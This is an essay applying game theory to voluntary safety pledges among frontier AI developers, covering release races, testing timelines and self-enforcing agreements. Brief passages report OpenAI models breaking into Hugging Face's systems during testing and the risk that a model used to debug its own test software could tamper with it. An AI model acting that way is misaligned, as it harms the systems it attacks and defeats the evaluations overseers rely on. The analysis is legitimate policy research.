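# Voluntary safety pledges among AI developers: when rivals can hold each other to later, safer releases

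## What rival AI developers promise each other, and the terms needed to judge it

A voluntary safety pledge is a public promise about safety that no law requires a company to make. Frontier developers, the companies building AI models at or near the highest capability available, have made such promises since at least 2018. Some have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, some to halt if a model proves too dangerous, and some have talked of slowing down if their competitors do too. A pledge can hold without government enforcement if each company would end up worse off by breaking it. Economists call such an agreement self-enforcing. Whether AI rivals can reach one depends on how much a company gains by moving first, whether it expects to face the same competitors again, what disasters would harm them all, and how well they can observe each other.

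Two of those competitors discussed a slowdown in public in January 2026, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, shared a panel on what would follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at almost any mental task. According to the Forum's transcript, Hassabis suggested that a "slightly slower pace" might be good, so that society could get the change right, but said it would need "some coordination". Amodei, who expected AGI within a year or two, replied that he preferred Hassabis's estimate of five to ten years and wished they had that long. When the moderator told him he could just slow down, Amodei said he couldn't, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" with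 them.

In a separate interview that week, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company was willing to pause. "I think so," he said, adding that it would be no use unless the whole world agreed on at least some minimum standards. The blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes the answer and a comment by the writer Robert Wright, who thought it "a pretty easy thing to say" because nobody expected the other companies to agree any time soon. Game theorists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it or by going back on it.

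Amodei's doubt about enforcement concerned foreign rivals, above all China. If the United States stopped selling China advanced chips, he said, the remaining competition would be "between me and Demis", which he was "very confident that we can work out", though he did not say how. Later accounts have blurred this distinction. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* described Amodei and Hassabis as caught in the same trap, and *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), opens by presenting Amodei's remark on enforcement as a puzzle about rival firms. Both also credit Amodei with the line "I would prefer that", which belongs to Hassabis in the Forum's transcript and in the one Gee (2026) published in *Letters #314/315*.

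### Testing, stopping and slowing

Developers' pledges differ a good deal in how hard they would be to keep. The easiest are promises to test and disclose. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, made such promises to the White House. They agreed to have people inside and outside the company probe their models for dangerous uses (red-teaming), share safety findings with one another, and publish more about what their models could and could not do. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien noted that the text left out how test results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could therefore find something alarming in its tests and still release the model without breaking its pledge.

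A promise to stop at a stated danger level closes that gap, at least in principle. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. But each company sets its own levels and does most of the measuring.

Promises to delay or slow down are the most demanding, because they can hand business to a competitor even when nobody has shown a particular model to be dangerous. In 2018, OpenAI made an unusual promise to stop competing with and start helping any other project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. Much of what developers have said about slowing down since then falls short of a pledge. In July 2026, Semafor reported, Hassabis proposed that developers share new models with a US standards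 body 30 days before launch, and that they might coordinate a slowdown if major risks came to light. This proposal binds nobody until the arrangement exists. The same caution applies to the September 2026 statements in which, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

### What competitors can see

A release is the moment when a company makes a model available to customers or the public. Everyone learns of it the day it happens, and a competitor can check the date against a promise in minutes. Outsiders can check very little else about a developer's conduct this easily. They mostly cannot tell how much effort went into safety testing, whether the testers had any power to stop the launch, or what the company did about a bad result. They also cannot easily see internal deployment, the use of a model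 inside the company alone, which can begin well before any release.

Suppose two developers agree to delay their next models for three months of safety work. One does the work. The other assigns its staff to train a successor, using the finished model to write much of the code. Both release on the agreed day, so they look the same to outsiders, but the second developer has skipped the safety work and gained a lead. A late release is also hard to interpret, because the developer may have held a model back or may have had nothing ready.

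With all the pledges above, outsiders can see some things, such as a release date, but not the work behind them. If a company promises to test and disclose, readers can see the published report but not how hard the testers tried. If it promises to stop at a danger level, outsiders depend on its own measurements to know whether it has reached that level. A delay in release is easy to confirm, but how much it improves safety depends on the source of the danger. If the main worry is misuse by customers, keeping the model off the market helps directly. Fudenberg and Koh assume in their mathematical model that the risk of disaster comes from developing the technology rather than from using it. Under that assumption, a company that postpones a release but keeps building does not reduce the risk.

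Observability is how quickly and reliably rivals or outsiders can tell whether a developer is keeping its pledge. It is separate from how strict the pledge is. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out that a vague agreement may have no clear line between keeping and breaking it, which leaves competitors with no definite breach to respond to. They add that a company may also fall short unintentionally, because it misjudged how much safety work its system needed. More openness would not fix that misjudgment, since the developer itself does not know how much work is needed.

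### Equilibrium and two games

Game theory helps us work out when developers would keep a promise. It describes a situation by the players, the choices open to them and the payoff each gets from every combination of choices. An equilibrium is a combination in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. For example, suppose two electronics makers, A and B, are each choosing a plug for their devices, which sell well only if the plugs match. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

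| | B: new plug | B: old plug |
|---|---|---|
| **A: new plug** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A: old plug** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

An equilibrium is an outcome, good or bad, in which nobody wants to change their choice alone. Both makers choosing the new plug is an equilibrium. So is both choosing the old one, even though each would earn more if they switched together.

Now suppose A and B are AI developers with models nearly ready. Each can release early or delay for more safety work. The numbers are invented, but their order makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

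| | B holds back | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A releases early** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by releasing early and 3 by waiting. If B releases early, A gets 1 by releasing early and 0 by waiting. A therefore does better by releasing early whatever B does. The same is true for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to release early and get 1 each. Promising each other to wait doesn't change these payoffs, so it doesn't change the result.

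If a developer that releases early on its own gets 2 rather than 4, and the other payoffs stay the same, the game becomes an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. The payoff might be lower because an accident with the developer's half-tested model could wreck the market for everyone, including itself.

| | B holds back | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A releases early** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

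Each developer now prefers to do whatever the other does, so both holding back and both releasing early are equilibria. The first is better, and the developers can reach it without an enforcer if each is confident enough that the other will hold back.

Transformer called the Davos predicament a prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer would release early even if it knew its rival was waiting. But Hassabis said he would favour a pause if the others paused, which describes an assurance game. We can't tell from his statement which game the companies are in. In both games, a developer does better when its rival holds back, so even one that plans to release early has reason to sound willing to wait.

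In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm keeps developing regardless of its rival when the risk of disaster is small relative to the profit from a more capable AI system. When the risk is large, the firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. Askell and colleagues point out that companies may also disagree about the risk. A cautious developer might believe it is in an assurance game while its rival believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma. The rival then releases early whatever the cautious developer does, and the cautious developer, expecting this, does best to release early too.

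The tables also represent a single, simultaneous choice, whereas real developers act in turn and react to what they see. For games that unfold over time, economists usually look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of plans in which each player's plan is its best reply to the others' from every point the game could reach, including points reached only after someone has broken the agreement. This requirement rules out empty threats. A threat to release an untested model the day after a rival releases early deters nobody if the company making it would not want to carry it out when the time came.

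### Five conditions for cooperation

Much of this way of thinking about AI safety pledges comes from a 2019 paper by Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI. They treated responsible development as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off cooperating but each believes it gains by not doing so. In most industries, customers, courts and regulators give companies reasons to make safe products. Askell and her colleagues argued that these reasons are weaker in AI, because buyers can hardly judge how safe a model is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. When one company cuts its safety work to go faster, its rivals fall behind and feel pressure to cut theirs. They may all end up in about the same positions as before, with riskier products.

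Cooperation, in this sense, means that developers maintain an acceptable level of safety work while competing on everything else. An agreement about the pace of development goes further, because pace is one of the things they compete on.

Their test for when a company should cooperate is a single inequality. Let *p* be the probability it gives to its rival's cooperating. Let *a* be its payoff when both cooperate, *b* when it cooperates alone, *c* when it alone defects, and *d* when both defect. It should cooperate if

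*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*.

With the prisoner's dilemma numbers above, the inequality becomes 3*p* > 3*p* + 1, which is false however much a developer trusts its rival. With the assurance game numbers, it becomes 3*p* > *p* + 1, so a developer should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Each of the five conditions that Askell and colleagues list changes one term of the inequality. The examples are from OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a plain-language summary.

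| Condition | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | Companies are open about the resources they put into safety |
| Shared upside | *a* rises | Fraud and risk specialists from different companies meet to improve their methods |
| Low exposure | *b* rises | EU rules require lead-free solder, so a firm that complies loses little to one that does not |
| Low advantage | *c* falls | A maker that departs from the USB standard has a plug that fits few devices |
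| Shared downside | *d* falls | After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear operators set up and paid for their own inspectorate |

The solder example depends on a law, which a voluntary pledge lacks. Makers follow the USB standard without a law because departing from it would hurt their own business.

The payoffs *a* and *c* count in proportion to *p*, while *b* and *d* count in proportion to 1 − *p*, so when trust is low, the payoff to a developer left waiting alone matters a lot. In the assurance game above, raising *b* by half a point cuts the trust a developer needs from one half to one third, while *a* must rise by a full point to do the same. A worse outcome when both release early cannot by itself solve a prisoner's dilemma, because as long as *c* is larger than *a*, a developer certain that its rival will wait still releases early. Fear of disaster changes that only if one reckless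 developer could cause the disaster alone, because then *c* falls along with *d*.

Askell and colleagues thought that one-off tables like these tend to be pessimistic. Rivals who meet again can reward restraint and retaliate against cheating, so a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble an assurance game. They also assumed that *c*, the prize for going first, is at least moderate, but conceded that this may be wrong for AI, since latecomers in other markets have often done better by building on the leader's research and waiting until they knew what customers wanted.

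## Why competing developers release earlier than they would choose alone

The tables above give each developer two choices, but a real developer picks a release date, and a rival's plans can lead it to pick an earlier one. Economists call moving early to get ahead of a rival "preemption".

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, modeled two firms adopting a technology that gets cheaper over time. Each firm wants to wait for a lower cost, but also to adopt before the other. If both plan to adopt on the same late date, either can gain by adopting slightly sooner, so the date keeps moving earlier until adopting first is no more profitable than adopting second. Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if the gain from adopting first is small enough, both firms adopting late is an equilibrium too.

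### Qi's model of release timing

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, applied this reasoning to AI. Two firms start building at the same moment and each chooses when to release. Qi makes four main assumptions:

- Quality rises with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly. In Qi's worked example, quality at time *t* is *q* = 1 − e^(−γ*t*), where γ is the speed of development.
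- The harm from a release falls as quality rises. In the example it is (1 − *q*)², multiplied by a weight λ.
- Whoever releases first gets a share α of the market, the first-mover share, and the other firm gets 1 − α. If they release together, they split the market equally.
- Profits are worth less the later they arrive, at a discount rate *r*.

A firm releasing at time *t* therefore earns e^(−*rt*) × *q* × its market share. Qi sets α = 0.7, γ = 1, *r* = 0.1 and λ = 1. Time is not measured in units such as months, but with these values an AI model reaches 63% of its maximum quality at *t* = 1.

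A firm with no rival waits to release its AI model until further gains in quality no longer make up for the delay in profits. This happens at *t* = 2.40, when the model has reached 91% of its maximum quality.

Suppose two firms both plan to release at *t* = 2.40. Each would earn 0.358. If one releases a moment sooner, it takes 70% of the market and earns 0.501, leaving 0.215 for the other. The other firm would then do better to release slightly sooner still, and the same reasoning applies to each new date. But the earlier the leader releases, the worse its product and the less its 70% is worth. At *t* = 0.38, the leader earns 0.215, the same as a firm that lets its rival lead and releases at 2.40. Neither firm wants to lead before then, so the first release comes at *t* = 0.38, when quality is only 32% of the maximum.

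Racing leaves each firm with 40% less than if both had waited until 2.40, so a pledge to wait could appeal to both.

Even if the first mover's share (α) is 0.55 instead of 0.7, the race still begins at 1.05, less than half the time a lone firm would wait. The race starts this early partly because Qi's model implausibly assumes that market share depends only on who released first. With α at 0.7, the leader keeps 70% of the market even after its rival releases something almost three times as good. If customers can switch easily, a firm gains much less by rushing out a poor product.

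Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, give several reasons to expect some lasting advantage from being first. Early users supply data that helps improve the product, and people find it hard to leave an AI agent that has learned their habits. They also point out that a developer with better internal AI models can build the next generation faster. This last advantage is a reason to develop quickly, but a company can gain it without releasing anything.

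### What the race costs

Qi measures social welfare by adding up the discounted value of both firms' AI models and subtracting the discounted harm.

| Outcome, according to Qi | Release date | Quality | Harm per release | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms race | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.46 | −0.587 |
| Both keep a pledge to wait | 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.008 | 0.702 |
| Social optimum | 2.64 | 0.93 | 0.005 | 0.705 |

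The middle row shows the outcome if both firms keep their word. They pledge to wait until 2.40 because that date maximizes their joint profit, and they ignore the harm to everyone else. Even so, they come within half a percent of the social optimum. If this were right, a pledge could work even if developers hardly cared about safety, as long as they stopped racing.

The first problem with this comparison is that both firms releasing at 0.38 is not an equilibrium. If they release together, they split the market and earn 0.153 each, but either could earn 0.215 by letting the other release first and waiting until 2.40. In Qi's own proof, each firm is indifferent at 0.38 between leading and following, which makes sense only if one leads and the other follows. The consistent outcome is therefore one early leader and one late follower, each earning 0.215. By Qi's welfare formula, this outcome scores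 about 0.06, much better than −0.587. A kept pledge would still improve on it, but by about half as much as Qi's figures imply.

The correction also undercuts Qi's prediction that major releases should cluster because rivals release simultaneously. Qi's main example is November 2025, when OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic all released new models. Qi counts four releases within six days, although the dates given run from November 12 to November 24. The releases were still close together, but the model, solved correctly, predicts a long gap between the leader and the follower, so something else must explain the clustering. Developers might, for example, keep nearly finished models ready and release them as soon as a rival does. Releases would also cluster if rivals had all waited and then released together, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's exception, so clustering is weak evidence of a race.

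The second problem is that pledges score near-perfectly only when the harm is mild. With λ = 1, releasing a completely undeveloped AI model does only as much harm as a perfect one does good. With λ = 10, the social optimum moves to about 3.29, but the firms still pledge to wait only until 2.40, because the harm falls on others. Welfare is then 0.585 with pledges and 0.673 at the optimum, a shortfall of 13%. Pledges would still prevent most of the damage, since without them an early leader and a late follower would produce welfare of about −4.0. But with λ above 55, even releases at 2.40 do more harm than good, so an agreement that only ends the race would still leave developers releasing too early.

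### Compulsory waiting periods

Qi also claims that compulsory waiting periods backfire, which matters for voluntary schemes too, such as the 30-day review that Hassabis proposed. In Qi's version, a firm announces that its AI model is finished, stops improving it, and waits a fixed time Δ before release. Qi argues that firms would respond by announcing exactly Δ earlier, so they would release a less developed product on the same date as before. For a wait of 0.19, half the time before the race begins, Qi puts welfare at −1.144, about twice as bad as with no waiting period.

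Qi's algebra does not support this. A waiting period delays the profits of both the leader and the follower by Δ, so it shrinks both payoffs by the same factor, e^(−*r*Δ). In the appendix, Qi divides both sides of the equation by this factor and gets back the original condition, whose solution is *t*\* = 0.38. Qi then gives the answer as *t*\* − Δ, which does not follow. The leader should announce at 0.38, when it would have released without the rule, and its product should be just as good.

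To keep the figures comparable, we retain Qi's assumption that both firms move together. The corrected welfare score is then −0.576, slightly better than −0.587 because the harm arrives later. A waiting period in this model therefore delays a release without changing how safe it is. It could do more good if developers kept improving their models while they waited, or if reviewers could catch and stop a dangerous release during that time. Qi acknowledges both possibilities.

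### When waiting makes a model safer

Qi's model treats quality and safety as the same thing, so more development always means less harm. This is reasonable for faults that developers know how to fix, such as safeguards that users can easily get around. But development also makes AI models more capable, and some of the new capabilities are dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh assume the opposite, that the risk comes from development itself.

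In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that AI's power was dangerously outpacing human control. If they are right, delaying a release helps only if the developer uses the time to make the model safer. A developer that spends the delay adding capabilities could release a more dangerous model.

Keeping a model off the market also doesn't prevent harm during development. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI start-up Hugging Face during safety testing by OpenAI. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, says that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". He was concerned that a capable model with bad aims could already do damage during training or internal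 tests.

For some dangers, who gets access first matters more than how long everyone waits. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) examines AI models that can find security flaws in software. If attackers and defenders get such a model on the same day, attackers gain more, because they only need to exploit a flaw while defenders have to build and test a repair. Giving defenders access first would reduce this advantage, but delaying the release equally for everyone would not give them that head start. In simulations whose inputs came from polling language models, early access for defenders was the developer's best choice in 80–95% of cases.

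In Choi and colleagues' model, testing before release catches only some unsafe systems, whereas release shows for certain whether a system is safe, and a firm can withdraw one that proves unsafe. Firms may rush because the first to release gains customers. But if testing is poor and the firms' systems are similar, each may prefer to let the other take the risk and learn from what happens. There can then be less early release than would maximize the firms' joint profits. This argument assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does lasting damage, so it hardly applies to a catastrophe that a single release could cause.

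Choi and colleagues also find cases in which a firm rushes only because it expects its rival to rush. They call this a race driven by "FOMO", the fear of missing out. A believable pledge could be enough to prevent this kind of race, as in the assurance game. In Qi's model, by contrast, each firm wants to go first even if it is sure its rival will wait.

Concern for safety can itself be a reason to hurry. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the "saviour premium". Suppose a developer thinks its own AGI has a probability π₁ of being safe and its rival's a probability π₂. Let *I* be the cost of going first and *D* the damage if the AGI turns out to be unsafe. The developer is willing to go first once the prize is worth at least

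(*I* − *D*(π₁ − π₂)) / π₁.

For example, let *I* = 40 and *D* = 100. A developer that gives both itself and its rival an 80% chance of being safe will go first if the prize is worth at least 50. If it gives the rival only a 60% chance, a prize of 25 is enough. Two developers can each believe they are the safer one, which gives both an extra reason to rush and can make it hard for them to agree to wait, even if both sincerely want AI to be safe.

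### How long testers get

It is hard to observe directly whether competition makes developers release too early, because nobody knows when each would have released without rivals. The time they allow for safety testing gives some indirect evidence.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days (relayed in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4, released in March 2023, but gave testers only days with o3, and sources said it wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). A person familiar with the o3 tests said that "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster" (Windows Central, *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes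 again*).

Published testing times show a less clear pattern. The blogger miclchen collected them from developers' and testers' reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking the results. The testers include METR, a nonprofit, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body.

| AI model | Release | Outside tester | Time reported |
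|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Under a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
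| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These testing periods have not shortened steadily. METR had longer with GPT-5 than with o1-preview a year earlier, and it had at least two weeks with o3, while other testers reportedly had only days. The figures also leave out the developers' own testing, and nobody published a figure for many other models. Still, most of these periods are much shorter than the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists as appropriate for most serious risks. GPT-5 comes closest, since METR first received a version of it four weeks before release.

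Testers can learn less about a model when they have little time with it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that with more time, testers can design tests for a particular model, fix faulty ones and run them again. It also notes that longer testing can interfere with release schedules. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

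Anthropic's own staff were also short of time when testing Opus 4.6, which came out a little over two months after Opus 4.5. The company's safety report on the model includes a section titled "On evaluation integrity under time pressure". According to thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic had used the model to debug the software that tested it. This is risky because a model with bad aims could tamper with its own tests.

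It is less clear how much of this pressure comes from rivals. OpenAI faced weaker competition when it was preparing GPT-4 than when it was preparing o3, which suggests that competition matters, but the company may also have become faster at testing. The Financial Times' sources blamed competition directly. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in 2026, but a company might refuse access for reasons other than speed.

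The clearest account of a schedule overriding safety concerns is a New York Times investigation, republished by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. The executives' reported reply shows that the release date took priority, but it doesn't show that a rival had set that date, because it mentions no competitor.

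## When repeated releases let a pledge enforce itself

Qi also considers whether the two firms would keep a pledge to wait. In this version of the model, each firm announces a minimum release date and then decides when to release. If the announcements are cheap talk, the firms ignore them and race as before, but if they are "credible", the firms can wait until an agreed date as late as 2.40.

Qi defines a credible pledge as one where rivals can see an early release and will punish it. But in the proof, Qi doesn't specify the punishment and instead assumes that early release is "no longer feasible" once a firm has pledged. A firm that makes a voluntary pledge can still release early, so Qi has assumed what the proof needed to show.

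In the appendix, Qi weighs the gain from cheating against the loss from later punishment, but has the cheater release at 0.38, the date when a race would begin. Cheating this way earns a firm 0.215, less than the 0.358 it would get by keeping its word, so no firm would do it. A cheater does best by releasing just before 2.40.

### Each model generation as a round

If the two firms each released only one model, nothing would stop them from cheating. But developers keep releasing new models, and a rival can respond to a broken pledge in the next generation. In the simplest plan, which game theorists call a trigger strategy, each firm waits for the agreed date until one of them breaks the pledge, and both race in every generation after that.

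Suppose both firms follow it. A firm that keeps the pledge earns 0.358 in every round. A firm that breaks it earns 0.501 once and 0.215 in every later round. Which is better depends on the continuation weight, δ, which measures how much a profit in the next round counts compared with the same profit now. It is low if the firm is impatient or if there may not be a next round. Keeping the pledge is worth 0.358/(1 − δ) in total, and breaking it is worth 0.501 + 0.215δ/(1 − δ). The pledge therefore holds if

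δ ≥ (0.501 − 0.358) / (0.501 − 0.215) = 0.5.

We calculated this threshold and the others below from Qi's example, except where we credit someone else. We assume that rivals notice every breach at once and never mistake something innocent for a breach.

A firm that cheats gains 0.143 now and loses 0.143 in each later round. When the discount factor δ is 0.5, the later losses are weighted by 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. These weights sum to 1, so the losses cancel the gain, and cheating brings no net benefit when δ is 0.5 or higher. In Qi's example, patience alone would make δ about 0.79 if each round began when the last one ended, so two firms that were sure of meeting again would keep their pledge.

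The same formula works for any repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment in which people played against an AI, a player earned 30 when both cooperated, 37 for cheating on a cooperator and 17 when both defected. A cheater gains 7 once and loses 13 in each later round, so the threshold is 7/20, or 0.35.

Repetition can help only if the players prefer joint restraint to a race. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players earn 2 each per round if both develop unsafely and 1 each if both develop safely. Unless the risk of disaster is large enough to make joint safety the better outcome, they have no reason to make a pledge.

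### More firms, and unequal ones

Now suppose *n* firms make the pledge. As in Qi's extension to more firms, the first to release takes 70% of the market and the others split the remaining 30% equally.

| Firms | Keep the pledge | Break it | Race in later rounds | Lowest δ that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.358 | 0.501 | 0.215 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.238 | 0.501 | 0.107 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.179 | 0.501 | 0.072 | 0.75 |
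| 6 | 0.119 | 0.501 | 0.043 | 0.83 |

With *n* firms, the threshold is always 1 − 1/*n*. A firm that cheats takes customers from all its rivals at once, but in each round of the race that follows, it loses only as much as it took from one rival. With six firms, the gain from cheating is five times the loss in a later round. For the four labs that endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, the threshold would be 0.75.

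The first-mover share, α, doesn't affect the threshold. A larger α makes cheating more profitable, but it also makes the later race worse for everyone, and the two effects cancel out. Qi claims that a smaller α makes cooperation easier, but that is true only if the firms punish a cheater by all releasing together at the early date. The two-firm threshold is then 0.375 when α is 0.6, 0.41 when it is 0.7 and 0.47 when it is 0.9. As we saw earlier, though, releasing together at that date isn't an equilibrium. Firms might still use a punishment harsher than an ordinary race, but they would need a further reason to carry it out. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, notes that a harsher punishment can sometimes sustain cooperation where a return to ordinary competition can't.

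The 1 − 1/*n* rule is familiar from the economics of price-fixing. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, derives it for firms that keep prices high without an explicit agreement. In the report's example, a cheater takes the whole market by charging slightly less than its rivals, and the price war that follows wipes out everyone's profits.

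More firms also make the race itself worse. In Qi's example, the race begins at 0.38 with two firms but at about 0.17 with three, because firms gain less from being a follower. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a separate model with a similar result, in which firms can sometimes benefit from credibly committing to go slower.

So far we have assumed that the firms are equal. If a pledge between two firms leaves one of them with 40% of the market, that firm will keep the pledge only if its δ is at least 0.75, because it has more to gain from cheating and less to lose afterwards. If it gets only 30%, it does no better under the pledge than in a race. A strong firm can also be hard to hold to a pledge. Ivaldi and colleagues show that a firm with lower costs has less to lose from a price war, because it can still make money at prices its rival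 can't match. A developer that builds models faster than its rivals may likewise have less to lose from a race.

In this model, a modest pledge is harder to keep than the one at 2.40. If two firms agree to wait only until 1, the threshold for δ rises from 0.5 to 0.62, because they lose less when the agreement collapses. A stricter pledge to wait until 3.29, the best date for society when releases do ten times as much harm, is only slightly harder to keep, with a threshold of 0.54. Each firm would earn about 3% less than by waiting until 2.40, so the difficulty would be getting them to agree to it.

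### When the race might end

These results depend on the firms expecting to meet again. If they know which round is the last, they will cheat in it, because nobody can punish them afterwards. Since they will cheat in the last round anyway, they have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) states that the only equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds "calls for defection in all rounds".

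AI developers don't know which round will be the last, but they may think it is close. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the next model settles the race, for example because its owner can use it to build successors faster than anyone can catch up. The chance of another round is then 60%, so δ can't be higher than 0.6 even for a perfectly patient firm. That is enough to sustain a pledge between two firms but not among three. With the discount rate in Qi's example, δ falls to 0.47, which isn't enough even for two.

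| Firms | Highest chance of the race ending, if firms are perfectly patient | Highest chance, with Qi's discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 36% |
| 3 | 33% | 15% |
| 4 | 25% | 5% |
| 6 | 17% | The pledge fails even if another round is certain |

Ivaldi and colleagues found the same effect in markets where one firm's invention may drive the others out. But in their model, cheating on price doesn't make a firm more likely to be the inventor. In AI, the developer that breaks a pledge may be more likely to win the race, which would make cheating even more tempting.

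Even if the race continues, some generations may matter much more than others. If the current generation is worth five times as much as a normal one, the gain from cheating is also five times as large, while later losses stay the same. The threshold for two firms rises from 0.5 to 0.83. Ivaldi and colleagues mention that the US government has used this logic to break up collusion among vaccine makers by buying in bulk. This made contracts larger and less frequent, so a company had more to gain from undercutting its rivals and longer to wait for their response. Small, frequent AI releases should therefore be easier to coordinate than large, rare ones.

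Growth, by contrast, makes cooperation easier because future rounds count for more. If each generation earns 50% more than the last, a δ of 0.6 becomes in effect 0.9. But Ivaldi and colleagues caution that growing markets also attract new competitors, which makes cooperation harder.

People disagree about whether AI has an endgame of this kind. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post, argues that countries can learn to cooperate on problems such as overfishing because they deal with each other repeatedly and see the damage, while AGI may arrive too quickly for either to help. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post, quotes a blunter version, "They win and you lose", to dispute the conclusion that everyone must race. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) said there was "only a limited period of time to set the conditions of the competition". This meant competition between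 the United States and China, but a developer that thought the same about its commercial rivals would put little weight on later rounds.

Even slight doubts about rivals' motives offer one theoretical way around the endgame problem. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) showed in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that such doubts can sustain cooperation for most of a long game with a known end, because a selfish player may cooperate to protect its reputation. This requires many rounds, so it would help little if the race were likely to end within two or three model generations.

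### Would rivals really race in response?

The threat to race is believable in that neither firm would back out alone, since racing is each firm's best choice once it expects the other to race. But both would earn more if they forgave the breach and started again, so they could back out together.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argued that a punishment like this may not deter anyone if the players can talk. A firm that expects its rival to forgive it can cheat, apologise and cheat again. Cartels face the same difficulty. *Renegotiation Proof Relational Contracts* (2013) points out that cartel members are all tempted to ignore a violation because price wars hurt every member.

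Farrell and Maskin's solution is a punishment that benefits the victim, who then has no reason to call it off. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the punishment is that the cheater cooperates for several rounds while the victim defects, and then both return to cooperating. Among AI developers, the cheater would let its rival release first for a few generations.

This is harder to arrange when timing matters, because the cheater can release just before its rival's planned date. Farrell and Maskin studied a similar problem, in which one firm can always undercut the other's price. They found that the victim has to choose its price at random, so that the cheater can't be sure of undercutting it, and that each firm must normally get almost a third of the profits. By our calculation, two equal firms in Qi's model could do the same with unpredictable release dates if they were patient enough.

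Theorists disagree about how much renegotiation weakens cooperation, especially in larger groups. Farrell and Maskin doubted that their own definitions suited more than two players, since some players might make a separate deal. Ali, Miller and Yang (2017), in *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement*, studied groups in which many partners punish anyone who cheats one of them. They found that the chance to renegotiate doesn't weaken enforcement if everyone can see what everyone else does.

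Punishing a cheater by racing also harms the public, because social welfare is far lower in every round of the race. A developer that pledged out of concern for safety would have to respond to a breach by releasing worse models itself.

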